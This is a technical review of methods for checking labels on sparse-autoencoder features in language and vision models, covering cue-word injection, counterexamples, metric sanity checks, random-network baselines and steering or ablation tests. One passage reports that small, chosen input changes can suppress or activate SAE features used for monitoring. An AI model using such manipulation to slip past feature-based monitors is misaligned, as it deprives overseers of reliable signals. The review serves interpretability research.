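| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

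Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates fall in the first three classes across their 14 main settings. Across all 22 settings, the share ranges from 43%, in both Gemma-2 models, to 96%, in a run that ranked candidates by how often they fire instead of by Cohen's d.

These percentages count features whose average activation rose, which is a weaker result than features activating where they had been inactive. They also include small effects. If activations are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.2 means that a text with injected words activates the feature more strongly than a text without them only 56% of the time. If only medium and large effects are counted, the range is 29% to 75% in the main settings and 8% to 20% in the Gemma-2 models.

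It is more useful to compare the effect of injected words with the response to real reasoning. For Gemma-3-4B at layer 22, the mathematics candidates had an average d of 0.89 between reasoning and web text, and 1.41 between web text with and without injected words. About three injected words moved these features more than whole passages of reasoning did. For Gemma-2-2B with the general questions, the two figures were 0.60 and 0.21, so the injected words reproduced only part of the difference between reasoning and web text. The two d values have different denominators, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that words explain most of the response in some models and much less in others.

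In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the average raw activation across candidate features was 417 on web text, 550 after words were injected and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two values as parity, but a few features with very large activations dominate the averages. The median candidate's activation was 26 on web text, 69 with injected words and 144 on reasoning text, so for a typical candidate the words accounted for well under half of the difference between web and reasoning text.

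The tokens a feature fires on would not have predicted these results. In Gemma-3-4B at layer 17, the median mathematics candidate had 27% of its activation on its 30 strongest tokens, the lowest share in the main settings. Injection still raised the activation of 90 of the 100 candidates.

### Does a response to words refute the label?

The test may be circular, because Ma and colleagues chose the tokens for activating the feature. Every feature has tokens that activate it most strongly, and a feature for dogs should fire on "puppy". The feature's response is evidence against the label "reasoning" only because three words do not amount to reasoning.

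The test is not circular, though, because a feature can fail to respond to its own strongest tokens when they are inserted into other text. If a feature tracked the state of an argument, its strongest tokens would be whatever words occurred at the crucial steps, perhaps "7" or "so", and inserting them into a recipe or a news report would barely activate it. Between 10% and 55% of the candidates in the main settings behaved this way.

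Ma and colleagues compare injected text with unedited text, but they describe no control with random words inserted in the same places. In the one setting for which they report the most effective strategy, it was putting the tokens at the start for about 70% of features. Any three disconnected words at the start of a text are odd, and some features may respond to the oddness. Inserting three common words that barely activate the feature would measure this, and the difference between the two conditions would be the effect of the chosen words.

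Classifying each feature by its best strategy causes few false alarms here. With 500 texts in each group, a feature with no response would reach a d of 0.2 under at least one of the eight strategies less than 1% of the time. This method will still move some features into a higher class.

The hardest objection to answer is that a cue word might evoke the concept itself. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and reasoning is likely to follow "Wait, let me check". A feature that represented "reasoning is under way, or about to start" would therefore fire on these words even in a gardening article. The label "reasoning" would then be imprecise, but more accurate than "the word *wait*".

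Two changes to the test could distinguish a feature for the cue word from a feature for expected reasoning. First, a researcher could use the word in a different sense, as in "the wait for a table was an hour". Only the feature for the word should still fire. Second, the researcher could exclude the injected tokens when measuring the response, because the maximum that Ma and colleagues use may well fall on the injected word. If the feature stays active on the ordinary words that follow, the cue has changed how the model processes the passage.

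### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to run a second test on the context-dependent features. Gemini received a feature's strongest tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote texts with that pattern but no reasoning, to test whether the feature would activate, and paraphrased the activating texts, to test whether the activation would drop. A paraphrase succeeded if the activation fell below 5% of the feature's maximum on the original texts. Gemini made five attempts of each kind per round, and the search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

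They tested up to 20 features per setting, for a total of 248 in the main settings and 126 in the others. None qualified as a reasoning feature. Gemini concluded that one feature responds to a purpose followed by an obligation, as in "To do this, one first needs to…", and this feature fired on directions for tourists visiting temple ruins. Another fired on a first-person account of filtering a colony's water supply "effectively" and "comprehensively". It stopped firing when a word problem about stickers was paraphrased to keep the arithmetic but drop phrases such as "I need to".

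With up to 50 attempts of each kind, a determined writer could perhaps find three counterexamples to any label, even a correct one. Running the same procedure on features with well-tested labels would show how often this happens. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and three-quarters of these features needed at most two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. This is somewhat reassuring, because counterexamples to these labels were evidently not rare.

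Some of these counterexamples may not be fair. The directions to the ruins are a doubtful example of text without reasoning, because working out what one must do first to reach a goal is a form of reasoning. Some paraphrases remove the reasoning along with the style. One original describes the writer thinking about recent advances in AI to answer a question, but its paraphrase only reports that generative AI is advancing quickly. The sticker sum is a much better counterexample, because the paraphrase keeps the inference and the feature still stops activating. Gemini also both wrote the test texts and made the final classification of each feature. Independent judges would be better placed to decide which texts contain reasoning.

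The results suggest that the features that stand out in comparisons of reasoning with other text mostly respond to how people write when they reason, and that few if any respond to reasoning regardless of wording. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out features that mix cue words with aspects of reasoning, or reasoning that a model spreads over many features. They also steered three of the candidate features, which tests whether the model uses them rather than what they respond to.

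### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. They imagine that the model's activation vector during reasoning has two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction $\mathbf{v}_1$. The second part, $\mathbf{g}$, represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, each perpendicular to the cue.

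An SAE wants to rebuild $\mathbf{h}$, but it pays a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. If it already has a feature for every direction, the best choice is to shrink each coordinate $x_i$ of $\mathbf{h}$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and to drop any coordinate smaller than that:

$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so the SAE drops anything below 0.2. The cue has size 1 and shrinks to 0.8. The varying part has the same total size, but if it spreads over 100 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.1 and falls below the cut-off. Measured by the sum of squares, about 1% of the varying part survives. With 4 directions, about half would survive. The theorem in the paper proves that, in general, the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, for a fixed penalty. A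 similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coordinates.

Unlike in absorption, no other feature activates instead. The SAE has all the right directions but still drops most of the information, because no single direction carries enough of it.

The argument depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all pieces of reasoning have in common. The varying part averages to zero, so it contains no shared direction for reasoning itself. If the model did have such a direction, with a size like the cue's, the SAE would keep it just as easily. The theorem therefore shows that an SAE will tend to keep the cue and lose the rest if reasoning is spread out in this way, but it cannot show that language models lack a reasoning direction. Ma and colleagues describe the analysis as a motivation for their experiments, and it seems right to treat it that way.

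### Taking an idea out of a text

Removing a labelled idea from a text can test the label, just as removing an object from a photograph can. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. To check the labels, they gave a language model one feature's label at a time and asked it to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature. They then compared the change in the targeted feature with the change in the others.

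Any paraphrase will disturb many features, so the targeted feature's shift is compared with that of other features. With a version of the detector that used only labels with an automated score above 0.7, the targeted feature shifted by 0.63 on a normalised scale in academic peer reviews, and the others shifted by 0.07. In a more varied collection of texts, the shifts were 0.25 and 0.22 with one version that used all the labels. The targeted feature moved more than the others in all twelve versions, and discarding the low-scoring labels widened the gap every time.

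The strong results for peer reviews may be partly due to the labels involved. Many of the most useful features there respond to a single word or punctuation mark, such as "thorough" or an opening square bracket, which a paraphrase can remove without disturbing anything else. Removing a concept like "reasoning" this way would be much harder.

A removal test also can't reveal a label that is too broad. In an example from Dugan and colleagues, a feature fires on "Tom" but only after "Hello", and its label mentions only "Tom". Deleting every "Tom" silences the feature, so the label passes. Adding "Tom" to a sentence without "Hello" would expose the mistake. Overly broad labels seem to be common. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with each feature's activations. Roughly half were almost perfect,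 and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### Adding an adjective

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a feature for shovels should survive the addition of the word "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this expectation on whole sets of features. They gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five compatible adjectives before the noun, with 200 such series in total. If $F_0$ is the set of features active on the noun in the plain sentence and $F_k$ the set active on the noun after $k$ adjectives, the share of features lost is

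$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

If 50 features fire on "shovel" and 15 of them do not fire on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 30%. The measured losses were typically between 20% and 60%, and they grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. Such losses are not inevitable for SAEs in general, since sufficiently wide SAEs kept the original features in artificial data that Bolik and colleagues built by adding known features together. SAEs that allow only a fixed number of active features are an exception, because any new feature has to displace an old one.

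In the middle layers of a small Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost features had fired at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers. About 80% of these previously active features had a value close to zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared, so most seem to have faded rather than been actively suppressed by the adjective.

The cause is still unknown. Feature directions overlap a little, so an adjective could push a neighbouring feature below its threshold. Bolik and colleagues think this effect is too small to explain the losses. Absorption could contribute if a feature for yellow tools activated in place of one for tools, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same pattern.

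The test counts every feature that fires on the noun, including some that may have nothing to do with shovels, so these losses do not mean that 20% to 60% of noun labels are wrong. For example, a feature for "the word straight after *a*" should stop firing on the noun when an adjective comes between them. Repeating the analysis with only the features labelled for the noun, and adding an empty modifier such as "certain" as a control, would give a fairer estimate of how often a correct response disappears.

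The result shows that one harmless word can change which features respond to an implant. A researcher who tests the label "shovel" with a single sentence could therefore find that the feature responds, or that it doesn't, by chance. Inserting the noun into many sentences, with and without adjectives, gives an estimate of how often the feature responds.

Ordinary variation is also milder than what an adversary could produce. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for small input changes that would manipulate SAE features. They succeeded in most of the scenarios they tried, with little effect on the underlying language model's activations. Such a search finds the worst cases, so it does not show how often a label fails on everyday text. But the worst cases matter in monitoring, where someone may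 choose words to suppress or activate a feature. Li and colleagues suggest that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

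## Checking the tests against cases with a known answer

A high score on a label test is evidence for the label only if a wrong label would have scored lower. To check this, a researcher needs features whose correct labels she already knows, so that she can run the test with both the correct label and a wrong one. Kopf and colleagues checked the CoSy test this way on the output neurons of image classifiers, but they chose the wrong labels at random, which made them easy to reject. A stricter check uses nearly correct labels, such as ones that are slightly too broad or too narrow.

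### Damaging a correct label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng put the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into a common form. Each evaluation starts from two lists with one entry per input. One holds the feature's activations, and the other records whether the concept is present, according to human raters, a labelled dataset, a language model or the prompt that generated the input. A *metric* then turns the two lists into a score.

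This lets researchers test a metric without making new pictures or texts. The *missing labels test* takes the correct concept list and randomly erases half of the marks showing that the concept is present, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds about as many false marks as there are true ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng required a fall of only more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

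The table shows the percentage of real neurons, from vision and language models, for which some of the metrics fell.

| Metric | Correct marks erased | False marks added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings on which the concept is present | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Sensitivity | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| AUC, ranking inputs by the label | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| AUC, ranking inputs by activation (as in CoSy) | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
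| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |

Only the metrics in the last two rows passed. Cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which are not shown, also passed. Intersection over union is the number of inputs with both the concept and a firing divided by the number with either.

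Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For example, suppose 100 of 100,000 photographs show dogs and another 100 show cats, and a feature fires on every dog photograph and no others. The correct label is "dog", and the competing label is the broader "dog or cat".

| Metric | "dog" | "dog or cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings on which the concept is present | 1 | 1 |
| AUC, ranking inputs by the label | 1 | 0.9995 |
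| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |

The first metric uses only the photographs on which the feature fires. All of them show dogs, and every dog is also "a dog or a cat", so both labels get a perfect score. Accuracy is the share of photographs on which the label and the feature agree, and the broad label's 100 mistakes barely lower it because 99,800 photographs show neither animal. Those photographs also keep the AUC high. F1 leaves them out, so it drops by a third however rare the concept is. In simulations with ideal neurons, AUC passed the extra labels test when the concept occurred in one input in a hundred and failed when it occurred in one in a thousand. Many SAE features fire on fewer than one input in a thousand.

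The opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow, matters more for implant tests. Suppose the feature fires on both dogs and cats, but its label is "dog". A researcher implants dogs, uses ordinary photographs as controls, and ranks all the pictures by activation. The few cats among the controls hardly affect the AUC, so the narrow label scores almost 1. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that this weakness is inherent in tests with generated inputs. Such tests count only the generated pictures as containing the concept, even though some controls contain it too. A metric that barely changes when those controls aren't marked as containing the concept works well here, but for the same reason it can't detect a label that is too narrow.

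One remedy is to check existing text as well as generated inputs, as the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL neurons did. Another is to choose the controls deliberately. If the controls in the example were 100 photographs of cats, the AUC for "dog" would be 0.5, because cats would no longer be rare among the controls.

The changes in these checks are random, whereas a real label that is too broad includes related things. For one vision transformer, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet. Each metric passed or failed as before, although some failures were milder. For example, AUC fell for 17% of neurons with random additions and for 52% with real broader categories.

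They also compared the metrics on neurons with known concepts by scoring every pairing of neuron and label and measuring how reliably the correct pairs ranked highest. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, but got only 0.66 when restricted to top and random inputs.

A metric can pass both checks and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passed both and came second in the comparison, at 0.87. But when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity's score on that network fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' scores did not change. The added constant carries no information about what a neuron responds to, so a good metric should ignore it.

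The checks also leave out rival cues such as "spider", which is neither a broader nor a narrower version of "spider web". Meissen and colleagues showed that F1, which passes both checks, can still give "spider" a high score for a feature that responds to webs. Testing for this would require another kind of damage, such as replacing the marks for webs with marks for spiders.

### Functions with a hidden rule

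Those checks test the metric, whereas *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests a whole procedure for finding labels. It gives language models more than 2,000 functions written for the purpose and asks them to work out what each one does. Most of the functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Another 200 are closer to features, because each takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the word is associated with a hidden concept. Of these, 60 respond to either of two concepts, like a feature with several meanings.

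The interpreter can call a function but can't see inside it. In one run, an agent built on GPT-4 first tested six unrelated words. "Car" scored 0.98 and the other five scored almost nothing. The agent then tried other means of transport, and "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to zero. It concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles; the hidden concept was "road transport".

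Even here the known answer is approximate, because the language model Vicuna-13B computes the associations between words and concepts. Words that people had chosen for a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words chosen for other concepts scored 0.08. But the road transport function gave "bicycle" only 0.41 and "scooter" 0.54, so "motor vehicles on roads" may be a more accurate description of it than the official answer.

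To score a description, another language model reads it and picks which of three examples belongs to the function, so guessing is right a third of the time. The two wrong examples come from other functions, and even a vague description can often rule them out. For functions on strings of letters, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on this test. When Schwettmann and colleagues instead ran the code that GPT-4 had written for the same functions, the success rate was 0.23. Random negatives also make detection too easy, because a vague description is often enough to reject them.

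The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On the functions with hidden concepts, the GPT-4 agent scored 0.56 when it chose all the words to test. GPT-4 scored 0.89 when it was given the function's outputs for ten fixed words, two of them related to the concept, and further experiments did not raise that score. Agents tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", which are no help in identifying a function for arachnids. On functions that map, for example, countries to capitals, combining fixed examples with experiments scored 0.92, compared with 0.74 for examples alone and 0.78 for experiments alone. So it seems sensible to use activating examples to find a candidate label and implants to test it.

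*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests much newer agents on interpretability research with SAEs. Claude Opus 5 scored 65 overall, Grok 4.6 scored 63, Gemini 3.8 Flash 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 57. The tasks differ from those in FIND, so these scores don't show how much agents have improved on FIND. On activation selectivity, the four models ranked in the same order as on a general index of model ability. With only four models, this would happen by chance one time in 24.

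### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is another case with a known answer. It has learned nothing, so a score meant to detect learned concepts should be low. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

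In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that a word never had the same vector twice, and scores dropped to about chance. The fuzzing test can therefore produce low scores, but even a random network can score high on it.

The likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time. An SAE can pick out those vectors, and a feature that fires on a single word is easy to label. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $i$, the *entropy* is

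$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a high score. These features fired on many different words that fitted one description. Features from the random networks mostly had low entropy, and their scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

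The examples show what an implant test could add. One feature in an untrained model fired on "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Part of its label was "nouns denoting people who train others". If this is right, the feature should activate on sentences about coaches or instructors but not on sentences about shoes. Another feature fired on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson", though its label mentioned religion. In both cases, using the same word in another sense exposes the label's mistake.

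Implant tests can still have this problem. If the label were "the word *trainers*", the feature would rightly pass, because it does respond to that word, but passing is not evidence that the network learned anything. A tester who implants a concept by always inserting its usual word could therefore get good results from a random network. Synonyms and paraphrases are a harder test, because with random word vectors "instructor" has no more in common with "trainers" than any other word does. However, one of the random versions kept the trained word vectors, so related words could still activate the same features there.

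Heap and colleagues ran no implant tests, so we do not know how many features from random networks would pass them. A fair comparison would require training a separate SAE on the random network, labeling its features in the same way and comparing the two pass rates. Heap and colleagues also say their result does not show that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. Averages can be similar even if the underlying features are very different.

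Randomising the SAE instead of the language model gives a similar result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) fixed either the feature directions or the features' activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance. A label for an SAE feature that matched none of the true ones could be accurate without naming a separate concept in the data.

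### Planted directions

When a ball moves left in a video, its position always changes too, so a feature for "ball on the left" will often become more active and could be mistaken for a feature that detects leftward motion. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, designed videos in which position can't cause this increase.

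Each video shows a white ball on a grey background. The ball's starting point is random and independent of how it moves, and the range of starting points extends far enough beyond the screen that, averaged over all starts, the ball is equally likely to be at any visible position in every frame. For each video, the test calculates how a feature's activation $\psi_t$, read at the ball's location, varies with some property of the motion $\tau_t$, such as speed:

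$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi_t\,(\tau_t - \bar\tau)$$

If the feature depends only on position, its expected activation is the same value $\mu$ in every frame. For a given pattern of motion, the expected value of $C$ is then $\mu$ times the average of $\tau_t - \bar\tau$, which is zero. If the average of $C$ across 3,000 videos is clearly different from zero, the feature therefore depends on something besides the ball's current position.

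The name "no false positives" is slightly too strong, because a finite sample can still produce one by chance. Li and colleagues correct for the number of features but not for testing five properties of motion, so the chance of at least one false positive per model could be as high as 25%. In practice, the test flagged none of the 768 directions or 6,144 SAE features in an image model that processes each frame separately and so cannot represent motion. In three kinds of video model, it flagged between 0.2% and 2.8% of SAE features.

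Nobody knows which features in those video models encode motion, so Li and colleagues built an artificial representation with 768 dimensions, in which 5 directions carried properties of the motion, 50 carried position and 100 carried facts about the video that never change. They added noise and tested directions that mixed motion with other content in known proportions. The proportion of motion is given by $\beta^2$, the share of a direction's squared length that lies along the motion directions.

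| Share of motion ($\beta^2$) | Directions flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 200 |
| 0.00001 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.000025 | 17 of 20 |
| 0.000063 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

The test correctly flagged no direction without motion. But it flagged every direction with a motion share of 0.000063, where more than 99.99% of the squared length had nothing to do with motion. "Motion" would be a poor label for such a direction. The test shows that some motion content is present, but a researcher still has to measure how much.

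The result was clearer for SAE features. Li and colleagues trained an SAE on the artificial representation, and the test flagged 8 of its 6,144 features. On average, 58% of the flagged features' squared length lay along the planted motion directions, compared with 0.3% for the others. So the flagged features were mostly about motion, but they did not exactly match the planted concepts.

The test also can't identify which property of motion a feature encodes. A feature flagged for speed might encode something else that varies with speed. A negative result doesn't rule out a feature for time, because a moving ball can't reveal a feature for gradually increasing brightness. A label such as "acceleration" needs further tests that vary acceleration while holding the other properties fixed.

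### What built cases leave out

In all of these cases, someone decided in advance what the right answer was. The concepts in FIND come from a database that already names them, and the motion directions are five quantities that physics textbooks define. Training pushes an output neuron to represent its class, but nothing comparable pushes a hidden neuron or an SAE feature towards a concept that people have a word for. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng warn that results from output neurons may not carry over.

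More realistic artificial data can narrow the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that earlier artificial tests were too small and too simple. Their data include concepts that tend to occur together, concepts that are special cases of others, and more concepts than dimensions. SAEs trained on the data show some of the same faults as SAEs trained on language models, such as reconstructing activations well without finding the right features. This is some evidence that the data are realistic in those respects, but they may still lack properties of language models that nobody has noticed yet.

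*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these data to check the benchmarks for comparing SAEs. Alongside 35 trained SAEs, it includes deliberately broken ones, with random weights or shuffled directions, and a perfect one built from the true features. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the broken ones last. Label tests could use the same design, with correct labels, shuffled labels and plausible labels that are slightly wrong.

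A failure on built cases is more informative than a success. If a test can't separate "dog" from "dog or cat" when the answer is known, we have little reason to trust it on a hidden neuron. Success shows only that the test can recognise the right label when it is among the candidates. For a real feature, the right label may be missing. If the feature tracks a pattern that no one has a word for, every candidate is wrong, but the test will still rank one of them first.

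## Whether the model uses what the feature responds to

An implant test measures only a feature's response. A feature can be correctly labeled "dog", as one in Yang and Kim's scene network might be, without affecting the output, because later layers don't use it or because other features carry the same information. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature inside the network while keeping the input fixed, and measure the effect on the output.

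### Ablation, steering and interchange

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a layer's activation vector, $f_i$ the feature's activation and $\mathbf{u}_i$ its direction. The three usual interventions all add some multiple of $\mathbf{u}_i$:

$$\text{ablation:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

$$\text{interchange:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_i^* - f_i)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

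Ablation removes the feature's contribution. Steering adds an amount $\alpha$ that the researcher picks. Interchange replaces the feature's value with $f_i^*$, its value on another input.

If ablation changes the output, the output depended on the feature at that point in the network. If the output doesn't change, the feature may still matter, because another component may carry the same information or make up for the loss. The result also depends on how widely the researcher ablates. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a direction for refusing instructions in the language model Gemma 2 2B-IT. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered the rate by 45 points.

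Steering shows that pushing the feature hard enough changes the output. But a large push can produce activations that no ordinary input produces, and these may set off computations that the model does not normally run. Interchange avoids extreme values by using only values that the feature has taken on real inputs. Even so, the borrowed value and the rest of the layer may form a combination that never occurs naturally.

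### A feature that steers the model but carries little

Che and Li's main test concerns two SAE features that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. One fires more on names of films, players, cities and songs that the model has learned facts about, and the other fires more on names it has not. The behaviour tested is abstention, where the model outputs a statement that it does not know, a refusal, or an objection that the thing does not exist, instead of an answer.

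Che and Li found the usual evidence for these features. On 800 held-out names, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature with an AUC of 0.75. They then steered with the unknown-entity feature by adding a vector in its direction, about twice as long as the activation vector, from the name to the end of the prompt. The model's abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%. Under the original scoring rule, which searched for set phrases, the steered rate would have been 92%, so the measured size of a steering effect depends partly on how the researcher scores the responses.

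However, the steering pushed the feature to about 118, while its highest natural value on a fresh set of 400 questions was 31.7. On these questions, Che and Li set the feature's value only at the last token of the name. At 15.5, near the top of the feature's ordinary range, abstention rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change that chance could explain. At 118, it rose to 49.0%. The feature clearly changed the model's behaviour only at almost four times its highest natural value. Even then, the effect was much smaller than with the published method, probably because that method also edits the tokens after the name.

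One test of the known-entity feature compared questions that used a common or a rare name for the same thing. For example, the model answers questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* better when they use that name than when they use "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the feature's value. Copying the feature's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points, while copying the whole activation vector at the same layer and token raised it by 10.6 points. The vector therefore contained information that helps the model answer, but this feature did not carry a measurable part of it.

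### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li turn interchange into a measurement by comparing its effect with the difference between two natural inputs. Each pair has a target input $c_1$, on which they expect the behaviour, and a comparison input $c_0$. The feature takes the values $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ on them. Write $B_{jk}$ for the average behaviour on input $c_j$ with the feature set to $Z_k$. The *natural contrast* is the gap between the two unedited inputs:

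$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = B_{11} - B_{00}$$

*Installation* puts the target's value into the comparison input, and *removal* puts the comparison's value into the target input:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{B_{11} - B_{00}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{B_{11} - B_{00}}$$

*Rescue* starts with an edit at an earlier layer that weakens both the feature and the behaviour, giving an average outcome of $B_U$. The researcher then restores the feature's natural value while the earlier edit stays in place, giving $B_{U+R}$. The score is the share of the lost behaviour that comes back:

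$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{B_{U+R} - B_U}{B_{11} - B_U}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the feature is a direction that Che and Li computed as the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. Over 400 pairs, the model abstained on 120 questions about known entities and 299 about unknown ones, a contrast of 179. Installing values from the unknown entities raised abstentions on questions about known entities from 120 to 280, so installation scores 160/179, or 0.89. Installing values from the paired known entities lowered abstentions on questions about unknown entities only from 299 to 287, so removal scores 12/179, or 0.07. The earlier edit cut abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought back 13 of those 50, or 0.26.

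At natural values, the direction is almost enough to make Llama abstain, yet Llama abstains nearly as often when the direction points the other way. Other components may carry the same information or compensate. Che and Li use the larger of the removal and rescue scores as their measure of use, because each test can miss components that the other detects. When several components carry the same information, removing one changes little, but restoring one can bring the behaviour back. Restoring one achieves little if the behaviour needs several components together, although removing one is then enough to stop it.

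| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement set, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The agreement set consists of 147 SAE features that help a small model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Its high scores show that the tests can detect a feature set the model uses. But the set is not a fair comparison for a single feature, because it covers all six layers at the token just before the verb, including the last layer's output. Editing it therefore leaves the model few other ways to choose the verb.

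The scores for the two single features are also imprecise, because they come from only 148 pairs. The 95% interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so this feature could carry a third of the contrast, but not most of it. The Gemma direction, tested on the same pairs, has a removal score of 0.61, so the model seems to use information about familiarity at the name, but little of that information appears to pass through either published feature.

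The results also depend on how a researcher writes a value into the network. For the agreement set, Che and Li compared adding the features' decoder directions with searching for a change that makes the SAE output almost exactly the requested feature values. The second method matched the requested values far more closely but reproduced the behaviour less well: installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the activation vector as input, not the SAE's feature values, and the two methods change that vector differently.

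### Predicting an intervention from activations

A feature can track a behaviour closely and have no effect on it. Because interventions take computing time, researchers often choose features by how well their activations track a behaviour, and assume that these will also be the best features for changing it. In a small example from Guo and colleagues, two features always have the same value in natural data, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first feature predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it alone does nothing. More natural data would not expose the error, and neither would an implant that raises both features together.

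The network's gradient contains the missing information. It gives the rate at which the output would change if each internal value changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for a prompt. If $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the edit and $F$ the output, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient prediction with a regression on the feature's activation, using four language models and tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. For features selected by an activation-based method, the gradient prediction was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the regression prediction. The results of small steering experiments matched the gradient prediction almost exactly. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to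 97% of cases, while the regression did so in 17% to 35%.

The regression did worse than a coin flip because it used only the last token, where many features that affected the answer never fire, and because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Averaging over all positions fixed most of this problem, but the regression still overestimated the effects overall.

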